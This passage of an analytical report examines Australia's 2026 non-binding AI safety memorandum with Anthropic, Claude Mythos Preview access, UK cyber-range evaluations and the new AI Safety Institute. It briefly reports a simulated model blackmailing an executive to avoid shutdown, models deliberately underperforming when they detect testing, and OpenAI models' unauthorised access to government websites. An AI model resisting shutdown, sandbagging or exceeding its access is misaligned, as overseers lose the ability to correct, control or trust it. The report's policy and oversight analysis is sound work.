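Clause 2.2 adds that Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and to work with research institutions, including on AI safety research. This, too, is a weak commitment. Clause 3.3 is firmer and states that Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with the government's data centre expectations. Those expectations are published, so anyone can check whether the company meets them, but there is no equivalent document for safety.

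### The closing terms

The last two paragraphs of the memorandum describe it as "a statement of intent" that "is not intended to have legal effect". Under Australian contract law, an agreement is binding only if the parties meant to create legal relations, and here they stated that they did not. The government therefore could not take Anthropic to court if it never took part in an evaluation, and Anthropic could not take the government to court if the government failed to do its part.

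The second paragraph first specifies that the memorandum gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in government purchasing, grants or regulatory decisions, leaves the government free to work with other companies in the same way, and does not "commit either party to future arrangements".

Safety testing can make officials reluctant to treat a company harshly, because they work closely with it and depend on it for access. The memorandum cannot prevent this, but under its text Anthropic at least can't cite its cooperation with Australia's AI Safety Institute as grounds for regulatory leniency.

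The last sentence allows the parties to "establish separate arrangements to support specific areas of collaboration". They could have done so without it, but it makes clear that any detailed terms on testing would have to be written elsewhere.

The memorandum has no end date, review, notice period for leaving, budget, named contact person or procedure for settling disagreements. These omissions are unsurprising in a document of this kind, but because of them the arrangement depends heavily on the people involved staying interested.

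The other clauses cover matters such as data from the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, and the data centre expectations. Alongside the memorandum, Anthropic announced A$3 million in Claude credits for four Australian research institutions.

### Three versions of the safety commitment

The department and Anthropic each published their own summary of the agreement. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources put out a news item with a list of what Anthropic "will" do, and Anthropic published an announcement dated 31 March, when it was still the previous day in California. On safety, they differ from the signed text and from each other:

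| | Signed text | Department's news item | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "joint safety and security evaluations" |
| Information | "Technical exchanges" to promote a shared understanding | "technical exchanges, and understanding emerging risks" | Anthropic will share its findings on model capabilities and risks |
| Early access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned only for existing arrangements abroad, which the Australian one "mirrors" |
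| Strength of the wording | The parties "intend to cooperate" | Anthropic "will" work with the institute | "a commitment"; "We will" |
| Legal effect | None | "non-legally-binding" | Not mentioned |

The ministers were more cautious than either. Ayres and Charlton (2026) wrote in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* that the memorandum "states Anthropic's intent" to work with Australia's AI Safety Institute on understanding cutting-edge capabilities. Their release gives more prominence to the data centre expectations and does not mention evaluations.

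Joint evaluations therefore appear in only one of the three versions in the table, the one that Anthropic wrote alone. The two sides may have discussed evaluations in private, and Anthropic may have been describing their plans. The promised meetings on the institute's "engagement model" would fit with this. Alternatively, Anthropic may have taken language from its arrangements with other countries and applied it to Australia before anyone had worked out the details. The released documents do not show which explanation is correct.

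Either way, the announcement does not contradict the memorandum, since "collaborations" is broad enough to include joint testing. But Anthropic described these promises as part of a commitment "central to the MOU", although safety takes up only two of the memorandum's thirteen numbered clauses, and part of one of those is about the company's expansion. Anthropic's promise to take part in evaluations still has some value, because journalists and officials can hold the company to a public statement. However, since only Anthropic made the promise, it can reinterpret it without asking the government.

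Some of the press coverage blurred this distinction. An AAP story republished as Michael West Media's *‘Better world’* (2026) said that the company would take part in safety and security evaluations "under the agreement". Capital Brief's *Anthropic signs MoU with federal government to collaborate on AI* more carefully described the sharing of findings as something the company "plans" to do. Rintoul's *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government*, in The Nightly, was the most inaccurate, because it gave a dollar value to a memorandum that contains no sum of money.

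### What the parties still had to settle

Anyone trying to run a joint safety evaluation on the basis of the signed text would soon get stuck on practical questions:

- **Which models?** The text does not name any or describe a type of model that would qualify. Anthropic could offer every major release, a single older model or none. Models that it uses only internally are another gap, since they can be more capable than anything on sale.
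- **When?** Testing could happen months before a release, a few days before it or well afterwards.
- **What access?** The text sets no minimum, so an ordinary customer account would satisfy it as well as a version without safeguards.
- **Who may publish?** The text does not say whether Australia's AI Safety Institute may publish its results, or whether Anthropic may review or veto them. The confidentiality deed might answer this, if it exists in signed form.
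- **What must Anthropic report?** Strictly speaking, nothing. The text does not list any incidents, test results or changes to safeguards that Anthropic would have to disclose, and it sets no deadlines.

The ministers' brief compared the memorandum to a "head agreement", which suggests that officials expected later agreements to deal with at least some of this. In business, a head agreement sets out general principles, and the parties then sign narrower contracts for each piece of work. The Treasury's own brief similarly called the memorandum an "umbrella" for more detailed arrangements.

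The memorandum only partly resembles a commercial head agreement, which often binds the parties to terms that apply to every later contract, such as rules on confidentiality or payment. The memorandum is not binding and contains no such rules, so the negotiators of a safety agreement would have to start almost from scratch. The brief also leaves open whether there would be a safety agreement, describing the later collaborations as "possibly negotiated". It does not mention a draft, a deadline or anyone responsible for writing the agreement.

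The government had decent reasons to proceed in this order. It could sign something during Amodei's visit, and Australia's AI Safety Institute could hire its testers before deciding what to ask for. Vague wording had not held Britain back, but Britain was already testing Anthropic's models when it signed, while Australia still had to build a working relationship with the company. Australia also passed up a chance to use some bargaining power, because Anthropic wanted a warm reception in Canberra for its new Sydney office and its data centre plans.

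### Reactions at the signing

The government mostly presented the memorandum as good news for investment. Ayres called it "a clear signal to Australians that we are open for business", and Charlton described it as a positive step towards having technology partners that share the country's values. Amodei emphasised safety more. He called Australia "a natural partner for responsible AI development" because of its investment in the field, and welcomed the memorandum as a formal foundation for the collaboration.

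The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, also welcomed the memorandum. Its chief executive, Elizabeth Whitelock, thought global partnerships were critical, but wanted them based on national priorities so that the whole economy would benefit.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, argued in the story that Michael West Media republished that making sure Anthropic's models are safe "won't be good enough", because Australians also use models from Google, OpenAI and others. He also urged the government to put real money into AI instead of relying on a memorandum that isn't legally binding.

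His first objection is correct but could apply to any agreement with a single company, and the government had already said it was open to making more. It later signed one with Microsoft, which Ayres and Charlton announced in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Microsoft*. The second objection is harder to answer, although money cannot buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses. iTnews' *Anthropic signs deal with federal government* noted that Australia had no specific AI legislation at the time. Without such legislation, access would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

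Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, took a similar view in *MOU signals positive intent but Australians deserve stronger action* (2026). She welcomed the memorandum as a sign of "long-overdue leadership" but warned that it fell short of what was needed. She thought the government had been too hands-off and that the National AI Plan did little to capture the opportunities of AI or manage its risks.

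The harshest response came from the Greens, whose communications and environment spokesperson, Senator Sarah Hanson-Young, was mainly worried about artists, journalists and the water and energy that data centres use. She argued in the Australian Greens' *Government must not sell out Australian artists and environment* (2026) that Australians had a right to know the details of what the government had agreed to. The government published the memorandum that same day, but it did not include the confidentiality deed or the plans for working with Anthropic, which the departments withheld when people asked for them later in the year.

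## Claude Mythos Preview and Australian access, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026, six days after Amodei signed the memorandum in Canberra, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. The company gave a limited group of organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The group included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

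Mythos was the first major model on which Anthropic could keep its promise to share findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute.

### Briefings without the model

In early April, Anthropic met the operators of Australia's energy, water, telecommunications, health and transport networks. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic briefed critical infrastructure providers on AI threat*, the company warned them that attackers could use advanced AI to disrupt essential services, but did not mention Mythos. The Department of Home Affairs confirmed the meetings and said it was preparing its own briefings. Amodei also warned the federal government about cyber risks during his visit. It is not known whether he told ministers about Mythos in private.

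Anthropic had a reasonable excuse for not telling the operators about Mythos before announcing it. Briefing a group of companies could easily have led to press coverage, and news of the model had already leaked once. Briefing a few officials in confidence would have been much less risky, and Anthropic and the government had spent part of March negotiating a confidentiality deed that might have covered it.

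Anthropic briefed officials before June. In *Australia gets AI tool too dangerous for public release*, Libatique cites an ABC report that the company spoke to staff of the Reserve Bank and the Treasury. Anthropic also briefed 170 representatives of "Systems of National Significance", the government's term for critical organisations such as banks, grocery chains and transport operators. The 170 may include people from the early April meetings.

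These briefings are the closest thing to risk-information sharing reported in the three months after the signing. Their content is not public, and Libatique does not mention Australia's AI Safety Institute among those briefed.

### Official responses in April and May

The Australian Signals Directorate published guidance on 9 April, two days after the announcement. The agency used Mythos as an example of what frontier AI could mean for cyber security and told organisations to make sure their basic protections were in place. When Information Age asked whether it had sought access to the model, the agency mentioned its partnerships with industry but did not answer the question. Anthropic told the magazine that it was coordinating with the US government on the "timing, scope, and structure of any international access".

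Capital Brief's *Australia’s big banks, super funds in high level talks over Anthropic’s Mythos* reported in April that the largest banks, insurers and pension funds were already discussing the model with financial regulators. Banks run complex systems, some of them decades old, so a model that finds overlooked bugs in old code poses a risk to them.

The Reserve Bank, which regulates the payments system, said it was "closely monitoring" Mythos and would keep assessing the implications with other regulators. ASIC, which regulates companies and markets, put out a similar statement. In *Anthropic's Mythos AI models under eye from RBA and ASIC*, payments consultant Brad Kelly said the Reserve Bank must think the threat is serious, because it is very deliberate in what it says about payments.

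On 22 April, ABC's *New AI Threat Looms but Australian Firms Don't Have Access* (2026) reported that Australian banks, power providers and infrastructure firms had no access to Mythos to test their systems. The next day, *Australia working with Anthropic over cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (Murdoch and Pal, 2026) quoted a spokesperson for Tony Burke, the minister for home affairs, as saying the government was working with companies like Anthropic "to make sure we are aware of emerging vulnerabilities".

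A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular piece of software, such as a bug in a web browser. If Anthropic tells the government about one, officials can press the affected organisations to install a fix. But they still learn little about how capable the model is, how often it fails or how well its safeguards work, which is the kind of information Anthropic had promised to Australia's AI Safety Institute. The spokesperson did not say whether Anthropic had passed on any vulnerabilities yet.

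On 30 April, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) wrote to all the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. Most of the letter (APRA 2026) concerns a review of how large financial firms were using AI in late 2025, before anyone outside Anthropic had reason to worry about Mythos. APRA found that some boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and some firms were too slow to install security fixes.

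Mythos made the second of these problems more urgent. In its media release, APRA said it expected models like Mythos to increase the probability, speed and scale of cyber attacks. It proposed no new requirements, but warned of stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement for firms that managed AI risks badly. ASIC followed with an open letter on 8 May, telling firms not to wait for advanced AI tools before improving their defences, according to the law firm Ashurst. In late June, the Australian Banking Association's *Weekly Update* (2026) noted that the Council of Financial Regulators had named frontier models as one source of elevated risk.

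APRA could punish a bank for neglecting its defences, but it did not supervise Anthropic. The banks had to prepare for a model that neither they nor their regulators could try out.

Until the June extension, Anthropic had given Mythos only to the American and British governments and around 50 mostly American companies and organisations, according to Information Age. While Australia waited for access, the company's chief lawyer flew there for closed-door meetings with senior officials. ABC's *AI firm Anthropic's 'dangerous' Mythos model fuelling government's desire to lure company* reported that Australian access was on the agenda.

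The Trump administration was partly responsible for the delay. Its officials opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access, citing security concerns, according to Tangermann in *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*.

### The British evaluation

While Australia waited, it could read a detailed evaluation of Mythos by the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested the model before its deployment and published the results in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test.

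The first was a set of "capture the flag" challenges like those in the 2024 evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but much harder. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The testers averaged the results of five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens.

A challenge of this kind tests a single skill, but a real attacker has to combine many steps, so the institute also built "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and has 32 steps, which the testers estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos finished the range in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and was the first model to finish it. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

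A second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos did not finish that one. In May, the institute reported on a newer version of the same model, which did better on both ranges, in UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*:

| Range | Mythos, first version | Mythos, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
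| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Not solved | 3 of 10 | Not solved |

The increase from three to six out of ten attempts on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If both versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is more interesting because no model had finished that range before.

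In the May post, the institute also estimated how quickly models are improving. It measured the length of a task by the time a human expert would need, and calculated the length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time. In February it had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend by a wide margin, but the testers could not tell whether a faster trend had begun, partly because their tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos solved all six every time, even with a low token limit.

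The ranges were easier targets than most real networks. They had no staff responding to attacks and few of the usual defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. They concluded that Mythos could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

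The Australian Signals Directorate relied on this work in its 30 April update, which summarised the British results and noted the missing defences (ASD, 2026). It said the model had often failed to progress in more complex environments, particularly between office systems and operational technology, and had needed extra guidance. ASD argued that this reinforced the view that existing defences still slow AI attacks when organisations use them properly.

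The published evaluation supports less than that. It does not mention extra guidance. Mythos got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower, and the testers warned that this did not necessarily show a weakness with operational technology. The range had no active defenders or the usual defensive tools, so the test could not show how well those defences work. The directorate may have had other information, since it was consulting its intelligence partners, but it cited the British institute. The newer version finished Cooling Tower within weeks.

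The directorate advised organisations to install fixes quickly, expose fewer systems to outside networks and rehearse their response to an attack, which was sound advice either way. But an agency with its own evaluation access could have checked why the model got stuck before treating that as reassuring.

The directorate wrote that researchers had already used cheap models that anyone can download to reproduce many of Mythos's techniques for finding flaws. It did not treat Mythos as a unique danger. Jamieson O'Reilly, an Australian security researcher, made a similar point to Information Age. He thought that security chiefs had reason to worry but were mistaken in believing they had 12 to 18 months to prepare.

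### The extension of Project Glasswing

Anthropic extended the programme on 2 June (3 June in Australia). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements before getting access. The announcement names no countries, but a spokesperson confirmed that Australian organisations were among the recipients.

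Members used Mythos for defence, scanning their software, writing fixes and checking new code before releasing it. The first members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic now regarded checking and fixing them as the bottleneck.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single release, according to ASD. Australians who use Firefox benefit from those fixes whether or not anyone in Australia has access to the model. But Cullen noted in *Australia now has access to Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* that human experts could confirm only about two in three of the flaws that Mythos had rated as high-risk. He worried that false reports would overwhelm unprepared security teams and that smaller companies would fall further behind.

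An Anthropic spokesperson told iTnews that access was "tightly scoped" to organisations that defend critical infrastructure or build and run systems in core sectors: power, water, healthcare, communications, financial services and national security (*Anthropic opens Claude Mythos Preview AI program to Australia*). The spokesperson would not name any recipients but said they were free to identify themselves.

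Capital Brief contacted nearly 40 companies and government agencies for *Confusion reigns as corporate Australia waits for Mythos*, and none would confirm that they had the model. It established that the four largest banks did not have it yet. The electricity grid operator Transgrid, the health insurer Medibank, the data centre company Macquarie Technology Group and the software firm InfoTrack said they did not have it either. Some organisations may have stayed quiet for security reasons, but no Australian company is publicly known to have received Mythos in June.

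The Australian Signals Directorate welcomed the extension to "the Australian government and other Australian private companies", according to Libatique. The statement does not name the government agencies involved, but the directorate was probably one of them. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported that its head, Abigail Bradshaw, told a parliamentary inquiry in September that the agency had access to "the most advanced frontier models available". The magazine linked her remark to its story on the June extension but did not quote her naming Mythos.

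There is no such evidence for Australia's AI Safety Institute. Neither Anthropic nor the directorate named it in June. In late May, the Australian Government announced an agreement between the institute and its British counterpart, and described the Australian institute as "currently being established". The phrase "the Australian government" could include the institute, but it was an unlikely candidate because the programme vets its members' security and the institute was still being set up.

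### Why defensive access is not an evaluation

If an agency runs Mythos on its payroll software and the model finds 12 real flaws, the agency can fix them and make the system safer. However, it does not know whether the software contained 12 flaws or 60, so it cannot tell whether the model found them all or missed most of them.

An evaluator would start with software that has 60 flaws experts already know about, have the model search it several times, and give other models the same task. If Mythos finds 12, it scores 20%, and the evaluator can compare that with the score of last year's model. This measures what the model can do but doesn't make any payroll system safer.

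The British institute had access to Mythos before deployment, when its findings could still have influenced how Anthropic released the model, whereas Australia got access two months after the announcement. An evaluator may also want a version without safeguards, the company's technical documents and permission to publish, none of which a defender needs.

The two kinds of access can overlap. The Australian Signals Directorate is the technical partner of Australia's AI Safety Institute. If Anthropic's terms allow it, the directorate could run tests with known answers on its own copy of the service and share the results with the institute. Those terms are not public, and no Australian body had published a test of Mythos by the end of June.

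Anthropic's plans also suggest that evaluation was not the main purpose. In its June announcement, the company listed "safety testers" among the groups it would prioritise in future expansions. It might already have admitted a few safety testers, but it did not mention them among the groups in the June intake.

### Whether the memorandum helped

The extension came two months after the memorandum, and the two may be connected. The best evidence is the visit by Anthropic's chief lawyer. By then the company had a formal relationship with the government, and officials had a reason to raise Mythos and people to raise it with. The memorandum's safety clause also covers national security, which is relevant to a model like Mythos.

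Anthropic's selection criteria leave some room for this explanation. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Australia has fewer than 30 million people, so an attack on a purely domestic water or power company would fall far short of that. Either the Australian recipients make software that people use around the world, or Anthropic chose them for a reason other than the number of potential victims, possibly good relations with the Australian government.

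The Information Age story cites a Financial Times list of eleven other countries that would reportedly gain access: France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium, Sweden, India, Japan and South Korea. NATO and the European Union's cyber security agency were reportedly also joining. According to The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic’s restricted AI model*, the Financial Times also reported that access now extended across the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

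Of the three countries whose arrangements Anthropic had likened to Australia's, only Japan is among the eleven newcomers. Japan signed its memorandum five months before Australia but apparently waited just as long for Mythos. France and Germany gained access at the same time, so there is no clear sign that a memorandum gave a country priority.

Anthropic's announcement of the extension mentions several weeks of close collaboration with the US government and others, but not the memorandum or any other agreement with a government's safety institute. The company had already said that it was coordinating with the US government on the timing and scope of foreign access.

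The simplest explanation is therefore that Australia received Mythos through a security programme for American allies and major software suppliers, and would probably have received it without the memorandum. The memorandum may still have made the discussions easier or helped to decide which Australian organisations received access. Neither side has explained how Anthropic chose the Australian recipients, so the public evidence cannot rule this out.

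On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions after three weeks, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

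## Australia's AI Safety Institute begins work, May to August 2026

Australia's AI Safety Institute had not opened when Amodei signed the memorandum on 1 April, and its first general manager had not started work. Charlton declared the institute "operational as of today" on 2 June, in *Speech to AFR AI Summit*. That was about two months later than officials had planned, but it met the target of the first half of 2026 that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had given in March.

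### The first staff

Kate Conroy started in May. A department spokesperson told ABC News that she was "general manager, AI governance", and that her team was working to establish the institute. The acting head of the AI governance branch had proposed the themes for the Anthropic safety meeting in March, so Conroy probably took over the group already planning those talks.

Conroy trained as a philosopher and specialised in the philosophy and psychology of statistics, according to ASPI's speaker biography, *Dr S. Kate Conroy*. That is a decent background for judging what a test score proves. She was previously chief scientist of a defence research centre on autonomous systems, and she leads work on responsible AI as an air force reservist.

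Paul Salmon was due to join her in July as safety science research lead. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney on 7 July, Charlton said the wider team included people who had worked at the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. Hiring them gives the institute some of the credibility with AI companies that outside experts had said it would need. They also know first-hand how governments test frontier models.

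Charlton did not give a staff number, but the budget gives a rough upper limit. If each employee costs A$250,000 a year including overheads, the A$10.5 million for 2026–27 would pay for 42 people, with nothing left for computing power or outside research. The next year's A$7.8 million would pay for 31. The team is probably smaller than that. The British institute has about 200 staff.

### Agreements with Britain and Canada

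Charlton told the Sydney forum that Australia had signed agreements with its British and Canadian partners in May. He said the agreements gave the institute access to shared testing methods, expertise and "intelligence on the risks of advanced AI systems".

He got one of the dates wrong. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026) was published on 5 March. According to the ministers' media release, Ayres and Charlton's *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*, Charlton signed it even earlier, at the AI summit in India, although the published text lists two officials as the signatories. The mistake is minor, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of the rest of the speech.

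The Canadian agreement covers exchanges of information and staff, joint research on measuring AI systems, and joint work on safeguards. Like the memorandum with Anthropic, it has no legal force, but it contains much more practical detail. Each side had 30 days to name a contact and 180 days, until around 1 September, to help write a joint workplan. Each side is expected to keep the other's information confidential, give notice before disclosing it, and coordinate public statements. Either can leave with six months' notice.

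The department therefore knew how to write terms like these, and had published a set less than four weeks before Amodei's visit. The memorandum with Anthropic includes none of them. This may be partly because two governments sharing test methods have less to disagree about than a government and a company with trade secrets.

The Canadian agreement also limits what Charlton called shared intelligence, because it does not authorise the exchange of anything with a security classification. If Canadian testers found that a model could help build a weapon and the government classified the result, they could not pass it to Australia under this agreement.

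Charlton and Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, were to sign the agreement between Australia and Britain in Canberra on 25 May. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists its aims as sharing information on capabilities, risks and testing practice, conducting joint research, and supporting the international testing network. The UK Government's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, puts more emphasis on cyber attacks and adds that the agreement would make staff exchanges possible.

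Australia could learn more about Claude from this agreement than from its agreement with Anthropic. The British institute had tested Claude models before release for two years, and in 2024 it shared its results on one of them with the Americans. It could also share results with Australia if its terms with Anthropic allow it, but whether they do is unclear because the overview does not cover developers' confidential information. Even if the institute shared its results, Australia could not choose the tests.

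### What Charlton said about testing

Charlton's speech of 7 July was the government's fullest public account of the institute up to that point. He described it as "already inside the engine rooms of frontier AI" and said it was testing the world's most powerful models. He later added that the institute was "already testing frontier AI models with technical partners" and had begun doing so in its first month of operations.

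Charlton did not identify the models, their developers, the partners or the methods, and he gave no results. He described the agreements with Britain and Canada and two research projects by name, but did not mention Anthropic or the memorandum.

Australia's AI Safety Institute uses the phrase "technical partners" on its website for a group "including the Australian Signals Directorate and CSIRO". The group may have other members, but the page lists technology companies separately. The most natural reading is therefore that the institute was testing models with other Australian government bodies.

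Such tests need no special help from a developer, because anyone can pay for access to a released model and the Cybench hacking challenges are public. Australian testers had already run Cybench in the network's exercise on AI agents, so a new team with a few experienced people could repeat that kind of work within weeks. This would explain how the institute started so quickly.

The directorate might have given the institute better access than a customer account. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to Australia the same week the institute opened, and the directorate was probably among the recipients. If the directorate let the institute's staff test Claude Mythos Preview, Charlton's statement about the most powerful models would be close to literally true. Such testing would be a joint safety evaluation only if Anthropic took part.

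Anthropic's two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are less likely candidates because American restrictions on foreign access to them lasted for most of the institute's first month. Unless Australian officials had an exemption, they would have had little time to test either model before Charlton spoke.

Charlton could also have meant the international testing network. But the only exercises the institute's website describes are the three Australia contributed to before the institute existed. He called the British and Canadian bodies "partner institutes" and did not mention a new exercise.

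That leaves a test with a developer, possibly Anthropic. The best evidence for it is the "engine rooms" line, since the engine room of frontier AI would presumably be inside a company that builds it. But that line was a flourish in the introduction, and Charlton did not repeat it in the factual passage later in the speech. He also had a good reason to announce a joint test if there was one. He was trying to convince a room of AI safety specialists that the institute had "hit the ground running", and early access to a Claude model would have impressed them far more than unnamed partners. Confidentiality could explain why he gave no results, but it is a weaker explanation for why he did not mention the partnership, which both sides had announced in April.

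There may have been a political reason to leave Anthropic out. One of Charlton's examples of dangerous behaviour was a simulation, which he attributed to "one of the major AI labs", in which a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. AAP's report on the speech, Dudley-Nicholson and Garbutt-Young's *'Deceiving' AI tech to be expanded in Australia*, identified the lab as Anthropic and opened with the company's wish to expand massively in Australia. Anthropic was reportedly offering to buy any data centre capacity that developers could deliver by mid-2027. Praising a safety partnership with Anthropic in the same speech would have invited awkward questions.

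The published evidence best fits tests of released models alongside Australian agencies. It does not rule out work with Anthropic, but the speech contains no good evidence of it.

### Signs of work with Anthropic up to December 2026

No published joint safety evaluation appears in Charlton's two speeches, the institute's description of its work, or the trade press account of Anthropic's October appearance before parliament. These sources and a few others contain weaker evidence of joint work.

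The closest official statement is one line on the website of Australia's AI Safety Institute. The institute lists "Collaborating on AI safety and security under memorandums of understanding with frontier AI labs" among the ways it draws on outside expertise. The line is in the present tense, and Anthropic is clearly one of the labs. But the page does not describe any activity under the memorandums, and its separate passage on joint testing covers only the international network. The wording would be accurate even if the collaboration consisted only of phone calls.

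Theo Hourmouzis, who runs Anthropic's business in Australia and New Zealand, gave evidence in August to a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, that was examining antisemitic content and hate speech. Australian Jewish News' *Investigations into digital platforms begin* reported his evidence under a heading about how Claude prevents harmful content. The evidence was the company's description of its own safeguards, not a test of them.

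On 6 October, Anthropic's special envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI. White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had "shared information about how the training works". In White's account, the remark came in an exchange about copyright and the use of people's data to train models, and Bleich went on to discuss the consequences for Anthropic's ability to operate in Australia. The remark therefore does not appear to refer to the risk-information sharing that Anthropic promised in April.

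*Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published on 12 November, is more relevant to how such tests would work. It is guidance for organisations that test the hacking abilities of AI models. It covers tests in which the model can run code or reach a network, and tests with its safeguards reduced or disabled to measure its full capability. The directorate advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, give it passwords that expire quickly, and practise shutting it down. It also warns them not to rely on instructions to the model to control it.

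This kind of test would give Australia the most information about a new Claude model. The guidance shows that the directorate has thought about how to run one safely, but it is written for any organisation and does not report a test that the directorate or the institute had run.

Anthropic and the institute may still have worked together. Early work may be too minor to announce, or the confidentiality deed, if signed, may cover it. Anthropic could also disclose Australian testing in a risk report or a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Officials could confirm it at Senate estimates, the hearings where senators question departments about their spending, or in written answers afterwards.

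Officials could say whether Anthropic has ever given the institute a model before release, and whether Anthropic staff have taken part in an Australian test, without revealing secrets or describing results. The British institute published far more than that about Mythos within weeks of the model's announcement.

### The memorandum with Microsoft

The institute's website refers to "frontier AI labs" in the plural. Besides Anthropic, the only company known to have a federal memorandum of this kind is Microsoft, which signed on 23 April. Microsoft builds some of its own models but is better known for selling other companies' models, especially OpenAI's, through its cloud services. OpenAI is not a party to the agreement.

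The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) shares much of its structure and wording with the one Anthropic signed three weeks earlier. The safety clauses are quite different:

| | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the main clause | One of the ways the parties "intend to cooperate" | Microsoft "will engage in technical exchanges and collaborative research" |
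| Subject | Emerging capabilities, opportunities and risks | Frontier capabilities, their risks and effective ways to reduce them |
| Evaluation methods | Not mentioned | Exchanges on "methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities" |
| Effects on users | Not mentioned | Overreliance, emotional dependency and companion chatbots |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Not named | Named as a partner in an existing cyber security initiative |
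| Joint evaluations, early access, incident reports | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Legal effect | None | None |

Microsoft's text is the better of the two on safety because it gives the institute specific subjects to work on. A reader could check in a year whether the two sides had published anything on emotional dependency on chatbots, for example, but couldn't check clause 2.1 of Anthropic's memorandum in this way.

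The department had circulated what it called final drafts of its memoranda with AI companies in early February, so it was probably negotiating both agreements at once. The difference between them may therefore come from the companies. Microsoft had a longer history with the Australian government, including the cyber security work, so it had more to write down. A less likely explanation is that officials learned from the first agreement and asked for more in the second.

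Neither text includes a commitment to provide access to models. Anthropic did announce publicly that it would take part in joint evaluations, while Microsoft's clauses concern research and methods. Under those clauses, a government could learn a lot about how Microsoft evaluates dangerous capabilities without running a test itself.

In its news item on the Microsoft deal, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources called these agreements "high-level, non-legally-binding arrangements" that signal an intent to collaborate and help build relationships. OpenAI had no such memorandum in September, when it apologised for its models' unauthorised access to government websites. As part of that apology, it promised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) to work with the country on how developers and governments disclose and respond to cyber incidents involving AI.

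### Research on interacting agents and human oversight

Charlton gave much more detail about two research projects than about testing frontier models. Both projects are with Australian research organisations and were still in progress in July.

The first, with the Gradient Institute, a Sydney research organisation, is about what happens when many AI agents interact. Charlton compared it to city traffic, which can jam even when every driver follows the rules. One question is how a malicious instruction or a simple error spreads from agent to agent.

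Testing agents one at a time may not be enough, because a moderate difference in how single agents behave can determine whether a problem stays small or spreads widely in a large network. Suppose each agent that accepts a bad instruction passes it on to three others. If recipients accept it 30% of the time, each affected agent affects 0.9 others on average, and the problem dies out. If they accept it 50% of the time, each affected agent affects 1.5 others on average, and the tenth round affects about 58 new agents.

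The two institutes are developing a framework to help researchers and policymakers understand such risks. Charlton described it as a foundation for future testing, so it is not itself an evaluation.

CSIRO leads the second project, with support from Australia's AI Safety Institute and British partners. It is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It focuses on how humans can oversee and verify the work of capable systems at scale.

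Part of the difficulty is the volume of work to check. If an agent makes 10,000 changes to a company's software overnight and 20 are harmful, a person who checks 100 changes at random has about an 82% chance of missing all 20. Checking more by hand quickly becomes too expensive, and an AI system that did the checking would need to be checked too. Charlton expected results later in 2026.

This research also affects how far anyone can trust safety test results. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) points to experiments in which models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse. An evaluator who cannot spot this may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless, even if the developer has provided good access.

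The projects are sensible choices for a small institute. Researchers can do much of this work with models that anyone can buy or download, so it does not depend on Anthropic's goodwill. For the same reason, we would learn very little from progress on this work about whether the memorandum is working.

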